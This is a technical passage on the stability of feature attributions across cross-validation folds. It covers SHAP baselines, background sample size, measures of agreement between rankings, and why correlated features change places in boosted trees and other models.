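If the feature has standard deviation $s$, the mean of one fold typically differs from the overall mean by $s\sqrt{(K-1)/N}$. Dividing by $K-1$ gives the typical distance between the training mean and the overall mean:

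$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{N(K-1)}}$$

With 100 rows and five folds, this is $0.05s$. If blood pressure has a standard deviation of 20 points, its baseline moves by about one point, and its attribution for every row in the fold moves by $b$ times that.

Global importance changes even less. Moving the baseline makes absolute attributions larger for rows on one side of it and smaller for rows on the other. For normally distributed features in this example, mean absolute attributions are on average about 1.1% larger with the training mean than with the overall mean, because each row shifts the overall mean slightly toward itself but a held-out row does not affect the training mean. The percentage is the same for every feature, so it does not favor any of them. In a single fold of 20 held-out rows, chance typically changes that figure by one or two percentage points.

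If the running example came from such a model, the scores of B and C would each change by about .003 on average. That is far less than the gap between them in any fold, so including the held-out rows in the baseline could not explain why B and C change places.

Drawing a random background sample also moves the baseline. The mean of $M$ background rows differs from the training mean by about $s/\sqrt M$, or somewhat less if the sample makes up a large part of the training set. The table compares the two effects for five folds, in units of $s$.

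| Rows in the data | Leaving out the held-out rows | Drawing 100 background rows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | .050 | None (all 80 training rows can serve) |
| 1,000 | .016 | .094 |
| 10,000 | .005 | .099 |

With 10,000 rows, the random choice of 100 rows for the background sample moves the baseline about 20 times as far as leaving out the held-out rows does.

### When the effect is larger

With only 20 rows, the shift in the baseline rises to $0.11s$. Skewed features can also cause large shifts in bigger data sets. Suppose 99 of 100 loan applicants earn \$50,000 and one earns \$5 million. The overall mean is \$99,500. The training mean is \$50,000 in the fold that holds out the rich applicant and about \$111,900 in the other four. An ordinary applicant is about \$61,900 below the baseline in four folds and at the baseline in the fifth. A median baseline would be \$50,000 in every fold.

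Some analysts want a baseline from one class only, for example to explain why the model treats a rejected applicant differently from accepted ones. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2022) lists two such backgrounds: training rows with a different label from the explained row, and training rows for which the model predicts a different class. If only ten of 100 rows belong to the class, each fold has about eight of them for training, and the shift is about $0.16s$, with $s$ now measured within the class. Selecting by label from all the data would also let the held-out rows' labels affect the explanation. Selecting by prediction makes the background depend on the trained model, so it can change with the seed even when the training rows stay the same.

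The most serious problem arises when an analyst tries several baselines and keeps the one that gives the best results on held-out rows. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) studied the deletion test, which replaces an image's most important pixels with baseline values and measures how quickly the model's output falls. They scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images and found that which methods came out best depended heavily on the baseline. They also proved that, in linear models, replacing features with zeros makes integrated gradients one of the best methods, while adding uniform noise favors saliency, which uses the gradient alone. An analyst should therefore fix the baseline in advance, or choose it by a further cross-validation inside the training rows.

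### Is a baseline from all the data leakage?

Data leakage usually means that information from the test rows reaches the model in training and makes its accuracy look better than it is. Lee and colleagues argue that using test rows in an explanation is not leakage. Their method, RelShap, is a version of SHAP that avoids impossible combinations of features, such as an applicant aged 35 whose life stage is "older". It finds rules in the data, such as that age determines life stage, and looks up the matching values. There is a practical reason to use all the data for this, because a search of only the training rows may find no match for a held-out applicant whose age does not occur among them.

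Lee and colleagues point out that all of this happens after training, so it cannot change the model or its accuracy. They add that the choice of reference rows has a negligible effect when the training rows and the full data have similar distributions.

Lee and colleagues are right about accuracy, but their argument covers only what happens after training. Scaling, imputation and encoding happen before training and affect the model, so step 1 of the procedure must exclude the held-out rows regardless. They did not measure the effect on the attributions. The calculation above supports their argument for ordinary features with a hundred rows or more, but not for very small samples or badly skewed features. In their experiments, they found the rules in the full data but took the reference rows from the training data.

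An analyst who reports attributions for held-out rows usually wants them to show what the whole pipeline, including the explanation, would produce for rows it has never seen. They strictly show this only if the baseline excludes those rows, which is the reason to compute it separately in each fold. A deletion test on held-out rows needs the same exclusion, because otherwise it fills in values partly derived from the rows being tested. A baseline computed from all the data does not invalidate the reported accuracy, but it means that tests of the explanation are no longer strictly out-of-sample.

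A shared baseline also removes one source of variation, so the folds will tend to agree slightly more on the ranking. That extra agreement is misleading if the analyst is assessing the training procedure and would rebuild the baseline whenever new data arrived. A shared baseline is better for comparing the K models with each other, because their attributions are then measured from the same reference. Rows set aside before cross-validation can provide one without involving any held-out rows.

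Published studies differ in which rows they use for the background sample. Šarčević and Frid drew theirs from the training rows, as did Tochadse and colleagues. Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Resting-State Magnetoencephalography Functional Connectivity in Cervical Spondylotic Myelopathy*, drew theirs from all available observations. They had brain recordings from 31 patients with a compressed spinal cord and 32 healthy people. After measuring accuracy by nested cross-validation, they retrained the best model on everyone and explained that final model. No held-out rows remained by then, so the background sample could not mix training rows with test rows.

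The resulting ranking describes how one trained model treats rows it has already seen, so it doesn't show how the attributions would vary between folds. Zhao and colleagues checked stability separately by recording which features their selection step kept in each fold. The selected sets had an average overlap of only 0.36, where 1 means identical sets, although seven features appeared in all five sets.

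### Each fold answers a slightly different question

A drawback of fold-wise baselines is that the output at the baseline differs between folds. Suppose the models from two folds both predict a risk of .62 for a patient, but their average outputs over the background samples are .30 and .35. The attributions then add up to .32 in the first fold and .27 in the second, even though the predicted risk is the same.

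Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, give an extreme example of how the baseline can change attributions. Their neural network predicted a high risk of death for a 67-year-old man. His age and sex accounted for much of the prediction when the baseline was the general population, but no longer mattered when it was other men over 60. Compared with those men, he might have had no cause for concern. Training sets from the same data differ far less than these two groups do, but switching the baseline from one training set to another has the same kind of effect.

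The simplest remedy is to report the output at the baseline for every fold. Readers can usually ignore a range of .30 to .31, but if the range is .20 to .40, the analyst should find out why before averaging the attributions. The cause may be a few extreme rows, a very small background sample, or models that make quite different predictions.

The other remedy is to average over more baselines. Chen, Lundberg and Lee proved that this gives the right answer for SHAP. If the background sample consists of rows $z^{(1)},\dots,z^{(M)}$, the average output when only the features in $S$ are known is

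$$v_x(S)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}f\bigl(x_S,\,z^{(i)}_{F\setminus S}\bigr)$$

The Shapley formula only weights and adds differences between such values, so the average can move outside it:

$$\phi_j(x;\,z^{(1)},\dots,z^{(M)})=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_j\bigl(x;\,z^{(i)}\bigr)$$

The SHAP value computed against a background distribution is the average of the SHAP values computed against each of its rows. The proof applies only when SHAP fills in absent features independently of the known ones, so it does not cover path-dependent TreeSHAP.

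For a fixed model, averaging the attributions over baselines built from each of the K training sets gives exactly the attributions for a baseline built from all the data, because each row belongs to K−1 of the K training sets and so carries equal weight. In cross-validation the model also changes, so this holds only approximately. Even so, when all the models explain the same rows, the shifts in the baseline largely cancel in the average of the signed attributions.

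The theorem also shows how to choose the size of the background sample. If a row's attributions for individual background rows have a standard deviation of .20, their average has a standard error of .02 with 100 background rows and about .006 with 1,000. An analyst can estimate this standard error from a single trained model.

### How many background rows are enough?

The shap documentation suggested 100 random training rows as an adequate background. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested this advice in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*. They trained a small neural network to predict deaths in intensive care from 21 variables, then explained its predictions for 13,476 admissions with 100 different background samples of each size from 100 to 1,000 rows.

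In theory, going from 100 to 1,000 background rows should cut the variance of the SHAP values to a tenth. The total variance fell from 153 to 11 for age and from 27 to 5 for heart rate. A new background sample seldom moved a variable far in the ranking, but it often swapped neighbors. Yuan and colleagues divided each ranking into quarters and measured how much two rankings overlapped in the variables in each quarter. The average overlap was 0.87 with 100 background rows and 0.92 with 1,000. A stricter score, based on whether neighboring variables keep exactly the same order, was 0.43 with 100 rows and reached only 0.64 with 1,000. The second quarter of the ranking was the least stable and the bottom quarter the most stable.

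*Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026), a study of a cement substitute made from slag, found very similar rankings with 50, 100, 150 and 200 background rows. But it compared averages over ten random states, and averaging removes much of the variation that Yuan and colleagues measured between single samples. An analyst who plans to use one background sample per fold should compare single samples too.

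To save computing time, software can condense the training rows into a few cluster centers with k-means. Hwang and colleagues found that this made attributions vary less between runs, but that the results could differ sharply from those computed with the full training set as background. Cluster centers are averages of rows, so they can miss the extreme values and unusual combinations found in real rows. The attributions become more repeatable because they are measured against a different, simpler background.

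Computing time grows in proportion to the number of background rows, so Yuan and colleagues recommend timing a trial run with 100 rows. If the trial takes ten minutes per fold, 1,000 rows will take more than eight hours for five folds.

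## Measuring agreement between folds

Five folds give ten pairs of models. In the running example, four of these pairs rank the features identically (folds 1, 3 and 5 with one another, and fold 2 with fold 4). In the other six, B and C have changed places. Different measures summarize these ten comparisons very differently:

| Measure | Running example | Expected from random rankings |
| --- | --- | --- |
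| Spearman correlation | .88 | 0 |
| Kendall correlation | .80 | 0 |
| Rank-biased overlap (p = .5) | .93 | .47 |
| Jaccard overlap of the top two | .60 | .39 |
| Chance-corrected overlap of the top two | .40 | 0 |
| Spread of B's rank, relative to chance | .49 | 1 |
| Flip rate of B and C | .60 | .50 |

High values mean good agreement in the first five rows and poor agreement in the last two. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, counted at least 15 stability measures in the literature on choosing which features to keep. They repeat a warning that researchers may choose, perhaps unintentionally, whichever measure makes their method look most stable, so it is safer to pick the measure before seeing the results.

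### Correlations between full rankings

Spearman's correlation compares a feature's positions in two rankings. If feature $j$ moves by $\Delta_j$ places and there are $m$ features, then

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_j\Delta_j^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

When B and C swap, each moves one place, so the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = .80. The correlation is 1 for four pairs of folds and .80 for the other six, so the mean is .88.

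Kendall's correlation is the share of feature pairs in the same order in both folds minus the share in opposite orders. Swapping two adjacent features reverses one of the six pairs, which gives 5/6 − 1/6 = .67 and an average of .80. Spearman's correlation squares the differences in rank, so it is more sensitive to one feature moving a long way.

Both correlations ignore the size of the scores and give a swap at the bottom of the list the same weight as one at the top. They can also be high when the folds agree only on the easier task of separating strong features from weak ones. Suppose a model has 48 features, and every fold sorts them correctly into four groups of 12 but orders the features within each group at random. The expected Spearman correlation between two folds is .94, because positions within the groups account for only 6% of the variance in ranks, or $(12^2-1)/(48^2-1)$. With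 $g$ equal groups and many features, the expected correlation is about $1-1/g^2$.

In *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection*, Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues (2026) trained tree ensembles to detect attacks in network traffic. They used conventional features plus a family of "entropy features", which describe how varied the traffic is. They computed mean absolute SHAP values on each of five held-out folds and compared them between all ten pairs of folds.

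| Data set | Features (entropy features) | Spearman, all features | Kendall, all features | Spearman, entropy features only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NSL-KDD | 48 (7) | .940 | .830 | .571 |
| CICIDS-2017 | 90 (12) | .914 | .797 | .656 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 52 (11) | .845 | .705 | .649 |

The first data set has 48 features and a Spearman correlation of .94, like the invented example. The invented rankings would have a Kendall correlation of only .77, so the order within the real groups was probably better than random, but the Spearman correlation alone could not have shown this.

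Bouke and colleagues cite the correlations of .84 to .94 as evidence that the entropy features receive reproducible attributions, but those figures cover all the features together. Among the entropy features alone, the correlations were .57 to .66. They attribute the lower figures to the small number of entropy features and to swaps between features with similar scores, some of which come from the same packet sizes. The small number helps explain why the correlation varied so much between pairs of folds (standard deviations of .15 to .23), but the swaps better explain the low average. The stability analysis also left out the study's fourth data set, on which the models detected fewer than half of the attacks.

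Other published correlations are similarly high, including those of the knowledge-tracing study. Ebinezer and Krishna (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence models using SHAP enhanced CatBoost, Bi-GRU with attention*, report .90 to .93 for insurance fraud. The insurance figures deserve little weight because the 4,000 claims were synthetic and the models' area under the ROC curve is about .98 in one table and .66 to .70 in another. Ebinezer and Krishna also report one correlation for each of the five folds without explaining what they compared each fold with. Comparing every pair of folds would give ten correlations.

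### Agreement at the top of the list

Readers usually care most about the leading features. The Jaccard overlap compares the top $k$ features of two rankings by dividing the number they share by the number that appear in either:

$$J_k=\frac{|A_k\cap B_k|}{|A_k\cup B_k|}$$

When B and C swap, the top-two lists are {A, B} and {A, C}. They share one feature out of three, so the overlap is .33, and the average over the ten pairs is .60. (Some papers report the shared fraction of each list instead. Two top-ten lists with eight features in common overlap by 80% on that scale but have a Jaccard overlap of .67.)

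The overlap depends heavily on $k$, the number of top-ranked features compared. In the running example, the average overlap is 1.00 for the top one, .60 for the top two and 1.00 for the top three. The overlap falls when the cutoff separates two features that trade places between folds, and swaps elsewhere have no effect. An analyst should therefore report the overlap for several values of $k$, unless the application fixes one.

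Average overlap avoids a single cut by taking the shared fraction at each depth from 1 to $k$ and averaging. Rank-biased overlap does the same with weights that shrink down the list:

$$\mathrm{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|A_d\cap B_d|}{d}$$

The weights describe a reader who starts at the top of the list and continues to each next feature with probability $p$. This reader looks at two features on average if $p$ is .5 and ten if $p$ is .9. The running example scores .93 with $p = .5$ and .97 with $p = .9$, since the two lists agree at every depth except 2. With so few features, these scores overstate the agreement, because any two rankings must agree once they include every feature.

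### Correcting for chance

Random lists overlap too, by an amount that depends on their length and the number of features. Two random top-20 lists drawn from 30 features share 13 on average, for a Jaccard overlap of about .5. With 5,000 features, they usually share none. An overlap of .5 between folds would therefore be unremarkable with 30 features but impressive with 5,000.

Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, proposed a correction in 2007. If two lists of $k$ features share $r$, and chance alone would give $k^2/m$, the index is

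$$\frac{r-k^2/m}{k-k^2/m}$$

The score is 1 for identical lists and 0 on average for random ones. In the running example, two random top-two lists share one feature on average. The six pairs of folds that disagree also share one feature, so they score 0. The other four pairs score 1, and the average over all ten is .40.

Kuncheva's index requires lists of equal length. Some procedures select a different number of features in each fold, and Nogueira and colleagues wanted a measure that would still work. They set out five requirements: a measure should accept lists of any length, fall whenever the selections become more variable, have fixed bounds, reach its maximum only when all the lists are identical, and have a constant expected value under random selection. None of the 15 existing measures met all five, so they built a new one. Write $q_j$ for the share of the $K$ folds that select feature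 $j$, and $\bar k$ for the average number selected. Then

$$\hat\Phi=1-\frac{\frac1m\sum_j\frac{K}{K-1}\,q_j(1-q_j)}{\frac{\bar k}{m}\left(1-\frac{\bar k}{m}\right)}$$

The numerator is the average variance of the selections, and the denominator is roughly what that variance would be if every feature had the same chance of selection. In the running example, all the folds put A in the top two, three put B there, two put C and none put D. This gives 1 − .15/.25 = .40, which matches Kuncheva's average, as it always does when the lists have equal length.

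Correcting for chance can considerably change how stable the selected features appear. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compared seven measures on all 16,384 combinations of two sets chosen from seven features, and the only measure without a chance correction behaved very differently from the rest. Most of the seven also count it as partial agreement when one fold selects a feature and another selects a close substitute, whereas all the measures described earlier count this as disagreement.

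### Single features and pairs

The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), which Ma and Zhang used, shows how much each feature's score varies between folds, which a single number for the whole ranking does not. It is .04 for A, .27 for B, .28 for C and .23 for D. D looks almost as unstable as B, yet it comes last in every fold. Its mean score is small, so even small fluctuations produce a large coefficient. The coefficient is useful for reporting the scores themselves, but it is a poor guide to whether the order will hold.

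The standard deviation of a feature's rank across folds measures agreement more directly. If the rankings of $m$ features were random, it would be $\sqrt{(m^2-1)/12}$, or 1.12 places with four features. B's rank has a standard deviation of 0.55, about half the chance level. In the intrusion study, the entropy features moved by an average of 3.9 to 8.9 places within the full ranking, or 28% to 37% of the chance level.

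When there are many features, they can move many places in the ranking even if the spread is far below chance. In *Causal Integrated Gradients*, Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) ranked 6,941 genes with three attribution methods, using networks trained from five seeds. With ranks expressed as a fraction of the list, the typical spread within the groups of genes they examined was between .05 and .19, compared with a chance level of .278. They reasonably describe the rankings as reproducible, but a spread of .10 is still about 700 places.

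The flip rate is calculated for one pair of features at a time. B and C are in opposite orders in six of the ten pairs of folds, so their flip rate is .60. Every other pair of features has a flip rate of zero, so the average over all six pairs of features is .10. This matches the Kendall result, because the mean Kendall correlation equals 1 minus twice the average flip rate.

With five models, a flip rate can only be 0, .40 or .60, so .60 is the worst possible result. A flip rate of 0 is weak evidence of stability. Suppose each model has a 20% chance of ranking C above B. Two independent models would then disagree 32% of the time, but all five would agree about a third of the time, and the order of B and C would look perfectly stable.

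### Shared training rows improve every figure

*Utilizing stability criteria in choosing feature selection methods yields reproducible results* (2020) describes the ideal test as drawing several data sets from the same population. Overlapping training sets fall short of this and lower the flip rate, the chance that two models disagree about the order of two inputs. Suppose input B outscores input C by .05 on average over training sets, and the difference is normally distributed with a standard deviation of .05. Each model then has about a 16% chance of wrongly ranking C first, whether or not its training set overlaps with another's. Two models trained on separate data disagree 27% of the time. If scores behave like averages over the training rows, the rate falls to 14% for two models from five-fold cross-validation and 9% for two from ten-fold.

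Correlations and overlaps rise for the same reason. Correcting for chance does not remove this increase, because the correction compares the folds with random rankings. Agreement figures from studies with different numbers of folds are therefore not directly comparable.

### MeGe and ReCo

The measures above usually compare one global ranking per fold. In *How Good is your Explanation?* (2020), Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues developed two measures that compare attributions for individual inputs, in their case images. They trained five networks, each without a different fold. For each image, they compared the attributions of the network that had not trained on it with those of each of the four that had. They avoided comparing two networks that had both trained on the image, because those might agree simply through overfitting.

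The distance between two sets of attributions is 1 minus the absolute value of their Spearman correlation. Mean generalizability, or MeGe, uses the comparisons in which both networks classify the image correctly. If their average distance is $\bar\delta$, then

$$\mathrm{MeGe}=\frac{1}{1+\bar\delta}$$

A score near 1 means that removing an image from training hardly changes its explanation. (By this formula, the score cannot fall below .5, yet some published values are as low as .36, which implies some further scaling. The scores are best used to compare methods within the paper.)

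Relative consistency, or ReCo, also uses the comparisons in which exactly one network is right. If two networks disagree about what an image shows, their explanations ought to differ as well. ReCo looks for the distance $\gamma$ that best separates the two kinds of comparison:

$$\mathrm{ReCo}=\max_\gamma\,\bigl[a(\gamma)+b(\gamma)-1\bigr]$$

Here $a(\gamma)$ is the share of distances up to $\gamma$ that come from comparisons where both networks are right, and $b(\gamma)$ is the share of distances above $\gamma$ that come from comparisons where only one is right. A score of 1 means perfect separation.

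The second measure is needed because attributions can agree for reasons unrelated to the model. A method that always ranked the features alphabetically would have a Spearman correlation of 1 in every comparison. Fel and colleagues found a milder case in methods that multiply the attribution by the input, such as integrated gradients. These methods give any pixel with a value of zero an attribution of zero, whatever the network, so explanations of the same image look alike. On 50 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, multiplying the gradient by the input raised MeGe from .40 to .50 but lowered ReCo from .20 to .17.

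Fel and colleagues also damaged their networks by adding noise to some layers or mislabeling up to 30% of the training images. MeGe and ReCo both fell as the damage increased. A fidelity score, which measures how well the attributions predict the effect of altering pixels on the output, barely changed. An explanation can describe a badly trained network accurately, so fidelity and stability have to be measured separately.

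### Does accuracy predict stability?

Results from the damaged networks suggest that better models have more stable attributions. Gan and colleagues cite two earlier works that linked accuracy to stability. One of these compared rankings from bootstrap samples using a version of Kendall's measure that gives more weight to swaps near the top. Gan and colleagues' own study, the largest described here on this question, found no link between accuracy and stability.

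They used 13 classification and 13 regression data sets, from 71 rows with 4,088 genes to 52,397 rows with 280 features. On each data set they tried up to 14 ways of scoring features:

- the coefficients of lasso, ridge and linear support vector models
- the built-in importance scores of decision trees, random forests and XGBoost
- six attribution methods for a small neural network, including integrated gradients
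- permutation importance and Shapley values

For each method, they made 100 random splits and trained on 70% of the rows each time. They then compared the lists of top features, with up to 30 features per list, using Jaccard overlap, average overlap and a top-$k$ version of Kendall's correlation.

No method was the most stable in every case. On one set of DNA data, permutation importance with a random forest had an average overlap above .9, while every other method was below .3. Rankings were more stable in regression than in classification. Different methods also tended to produce different rankings on the same data, even when their models were about equally accurate.

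On most data sets, the more accurate methods were no more stable than the others. Accuracy and stability were significantly related in only two, and in one of those the relationship came from neural networks that scored almost zero on both measures. Gan and colleagues also compared each method's results across data sets and found that several methods were somewhat more stable where they were more accurate, but none of these trends was significant.

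The study found that attributions are less stable than predictions, but it scored the two on different scales, so they are hard to compare. For predictions in classification, it turns the entropy of a row's predicted classes into a score between 0 and 1. A row that gets the same class in 90 of 100 runs, and one other class in the rest, scores .72. Two top-ten lists that share nine features have a Jaccard overlap of .82. It is hard to say which result is more stable. The conclusion is still plausible, since Kim's gene lists showed the same pattern with simpler measures.

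The evidence also doesn't fully support the claim of "no association". Six of the 14 methods explain the same kind of neural network, so they have nearly the same accuracy however much their stability differs. The comparisons across data sets use at most 13 points per task, and the data sets differ enormously in size, which could easily hide a moderate relationship.

Most of Gan and colleagues' findings fit the brain-imaging study of 5,260 children, in which reliability depended on how predictable the trait was but not consistently on how accurate the algorithm was. A stronger signal in the data probably improves both accuracy and stability, while the choice among reasonably good models can change stability a great deal without affecting accuracy. For example, Fel and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small images, to compare ordinary networks with "1-Lipschitz" networks, whose output can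 change no more than their input does. All the networks were about 78% accurate, but with the SmoothGrad attribution method, ReCo was .15 for the ordinary networks and .90 for the constrained ones.

Poor accuracy is therefore a good reason to distrust a ranking, but good accuracy is not much of a reason to trust one.

### Is there a threshold for "stable"?

No general threshold for acceptable agreement has a justification beyond convention. The measure of Nogueira and colleagues is mathematically the same as Fleiss's kappa, a statistic for agreement between raters, with folds as the raters. Under a common rule of thumb for kappa, values above .75 are excellent and values below .40 are poor, which would put the running example exactly on the border. Nogueira and colleagues provide a test of whether the true stability exceeds a threshold, but they leave the threshold to the user. Even a Spearman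 correlation of .94 can be too low if the order within a group matters, as the example of the four shuffled groups shows.

A threshold for agreement between folds is easier to defend when it is based on how the ranking will be used. If a bank must tell rejected applicants the four main reasons for a decision, the order of the first two may not matter, but a swap between fourth and fifth place changes which reasons the applicant is given. The bank can set the threshold by deciding how often it would accept such a swap.

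Flip rates are the most convenient measure for this because they translate into a share of models. The 10% limit that Caraker and colleagues used means that about 5% of models reverse the usual order of the two features. The analyst must still judge whether that is acceptable. The limit also determines how many models the analyst needs, because the smallest nonzero flip rate that $K$ models can produce is $2/K$. With five folds, that is .40. Observing a nonzero flip rate as low as 10% takes at least 20 models.

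## Why correlated features change places

Suppose B and C in the running example are two measurements of nearly the same thing, such as the perimeter and the area of a tumor. A model can rely on either one and predict almost equally well, so small changes in the rows or the seed can shift importance from one to the other.

A linear model shows how little this shift costs in accuracy. Let B and C each have variance 1, let their correlation be $r$, and let the outcome be .5B + .5C plus noise with variance 1. Moving an amount $d$ of weight from C to B changes each prediction by $d(B-C)$, which raises the mean squared error by

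$$d^2\,\mathrm{Var}(B-C)=2d^2(1-r)$$

A model that uses only B, with a weight of 1, has $d=.5$. Its error is 50% higher than the best model's if the features are uncorrelated, 5% higher if their correlation is .9, and 1% higher if it is .98. A model that uses only C has the same error. When the features have a correlation of .98, so do the two models' predictions, yet all the importance goes to B in one model and to C in the other.

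### How boosting divides the credit

XGBoost uses gradient boosting, so each new tree fits the residuals, or remaining errors, of the earlier ones. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) argues that this gives a lasting advantage to whichever correlated feature the first tree happens to use. If that feature is B, the first split removes much of the signal that B and C share. C then has little to add, and B still predicts the residuals slightly better, so later trees keep splitting on B.

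They illustrate this with two steps of linear boosting, where each step regresses the residuals on one feature and adds a fraction $\eta$ of the fit to the model. The outcome is B plus noise, so C predicts it only through its correlation $r$ with B. After a first step on B, a second step on B has a gain of $(1-\eta)^2$ and a second step on C has a gain of $r^2(1-\eta)^2$. The gain from B is larger by a factor of $1/r^2$, or 1.23 when $r = .9$, so boosting picks B again.

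B was ahead by the same factor before the first step, so this example does not show an advantage from going first. When B and C are equally useful, going first is a disadvantage at the next step. A step on B multiplies the residuals' covariance with B by $1-\eta$ and their covariance with C by the larger factor $1-\eta r$, so the next step uses C. Linear boosting then alternates between the two features, and neither builds up a lead. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that real tree ensembles break the alternation because trees split at thresholds, have several levels, and often use only a random subset of the columns.

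The evidence that one correlated feature keeps its lead over the others comes from experiments. In simulated data with groups of five equally important features correlated at .9, the top feature's share of its group's importance grew steadily as a single model added trees. That share stayed flat when the same number of trees came from independently trained models whose importance scores were averaged.

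A single model with about 15,000 trees also ranked features less consistently than an ordinary tuned model. When the features had a correlation of .9, the mean Spearman correlation between repeated runs was .938 for the large model and .958 for the ordinary one. But the large model was also less consistent when the features were uncorrelated (.955 against .972), and at .9 its prediction error was about 20% higher. Poor fit may explain part of the difference.

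### How large the lead is

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker and colleagues derive a formula for the size of the lead. Once a model has used B, only a share $1-r^2$ of C's variance is new information. They assume that the trees split on B and C in the proportion 1 to $1-r^2$, and that a feature's importance is proportional to its number of splits. The ratio of the leading feature's importance to its partner's is then

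$$\frac{1}{1-r^2}$$

But a single split cannot capture all of a feature's signal. Splitting a normally distributed feature at its median captures $2/\pi$, or about 64%, of its variance. The corrected ratio is $1/(1-\alpha r^2)$, where $\alpha$ is the share that the trees capture. The table compares both formulas with split counts from XGBoost models of 100 trees, trained on features in two groups of five. Stumps are trees with a single split.

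| Correlation | .3 | .5 | .7 | .9 | .95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple formula | 1.10 | 1.33 | 1.96 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
| Corrected formula, α = .60 | 1.06 | 1.18 | 1.42 | 1.95 | 2.18 |
| Stumps | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Trees of depth 3 | 1.19 | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Trees of depth 6 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| Trees of depth 10 | 2.23 | 2.25 | 2.28 | 2.49 | 2.62 |

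The simple formula gives far too high a ratio for strongly correlated features. At a correlation of .9, it gives 5.26, but the observed ratio for stumps is 1.99. With the best-fitting $\alpha$ of .60, the corrected formula closely matches the ratios for stumps at correlations of .7 and above, but is too low below that. Caraker and colleagues report that the correction explains 89% of the variance for stumps. As the correlation approaches 1, the simple ratio grows without limit, but the corrected one levels off at 2.5.

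Neither formula describes deeper trees well. At depth 3 the ratio barely depends on the correlation, and at depth 10 it is above 2 even for weakly correlated features. These models also used a learning rate of 1, ten times the rate in the paper's main experiments. The formulas are a reasonable guide to the direction of the effect in boosting, but not to its size in a particular model.

### Lasso, random forests and neural networks

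The lasso is a linear regression with a penalty on the total size of the coefficients, which sets some of them to exactly zero. For two standardized features with positive coefficients, the penalty subtracts the same amount from each least-squares coefficient, so the smaller one reaches zero first. When the features are strongly correlated, chance largely decides which one is smaller. The difference between the two least-squares coefficients has a standard deviation of

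$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n(1-r)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. With 100 rows and $\sigma=1$, this is .14 for uncorrelated features, .45 at a correlation of .9 and 1.0 at .98. The true coefficients in the example above are both .5, so at .98 the lasso will often keep one feature and drop the other.

The lasso keeps both features of a correlated pair if both coefficients are larger than the amount it subtracts, which is common at moderate correlations. Caraker and colleagues idealize the lasso as always keeping exactly one feature of a correlated group, which makes the importance ratio infinite at any positive correlation.

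Random forests train each tree separately on its own bootstrap sample, so a split on B in one tree does not affect the next. If each of 500 trees split on B or C with equal probability, B would typically be used in 239 to 261 of them, and the ratio of B to C would approach 1 as the forest grew. But the bootstrap samples all come from one data set. If B fits that data slightly better than C, many of the trees will split on B instead of C, and adding trees will not remove the imbalance.

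Spreading the credit evenly also leaves the scores so close together that a little noise can reorder them. In the simulations in *First-Mover Bias*, random forests had a mean Spearman correlation of .978 between runs, but their agreement on the top five features was only .375. Caraker and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the forests' less accurate predictions.

If two inputs to a neural network were identical, every gradient step would change their weights by the same amount, so any difference between their initial weights would survive training. Two inputs with a correlation of .98 come close to this, which helps explain why worst perimeter and worst area so often swapped places between the networks trained on the breast cancer data.

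### Flip rates depend on the gap as well as the correlation

In their main simulation, Caraker and colleagues generated 20 features in four groups of five and trained 50 XGBoost models. At a correlation of .9, two features from the same group had a flip rate of 48%, close to the 50% expected if each model ordered them at random. The rate was below 2% for features from different groups.

Correlation alone does not explain the 48% flip rate. A smaller simulation in the same paper gave within-group flip rates of 18.7% at a correlation of .9 and 16.0% at .5. These rates may be lower because retraining on the same rows preserves any difference in importance that those rows happen to produce, even between features that are equally important in the population.

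The breast cancer data show the same thing with real measurements:

| Pair of features | Correlation | Flip rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst radius, worst perimeter | .99 | 36% |
| Mean radius, mean perimeter | .99 | 28% |
| Worst perimeter, worst area | .98 | 48% |
| Mean concavity, mean concave points | .96 | 42% |
| Mean area, mean concave points | .82 | 2% |

Correlated features change places when their importance is similar, and the most strongly correlated pairs are not the least stable. Worst perimeter and worst area have almost the same mean absolute SHAP value, .940 and .901, and their order is close to random. Mean area and mean concave points are also strongly correlated, but they rarely swap because one is clearly more important than the other.

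Both effects fit into one formula. Let $\Delta$ be the average difference between two features' scores and $\sigma$ its standard deviation across trained models. If the difference is roughly normal, the share of models that reverse the usual order is

$$p=\Phi(-\Delta/\sigma)$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, and the flip rate is $2p(1-p)$. For the worst perimeter and worst area, $\Delta/\sigma$ is about .15. This gives $p=.44$ and a flip rate of 49%, close to the observed 48%. If $\Delta$ were twice $\sigma$, the flip rate would be 4%. Correlation tends to increase $\sigma$, because it lets models trade one feature for the other.

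Even strongly correlated features can keep their order if one is much more important than the other. In data on 32,581 loans, the borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of .86, but age was about three times as important, and no correlated pair was unstable. In a simulation where only one of two features affected the outcome, their order was the same in all 50 repetitions at a correlation of .9.

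The required size of the gap is less certain. Caraker and colleagues varied the true effects of two features around an average of 1. At correlations of .5 and .7, effects of 1.1 and .9 were enough to eliminate flips. At .95, the flip rate was still 27% with effects of 1.5 and .5. Their results for a correlation of .9 conflict. With effects of 1.1 and .9, the flip rate is 48% in one table and zero in another, though it is about 50% in both when the effects are equal.

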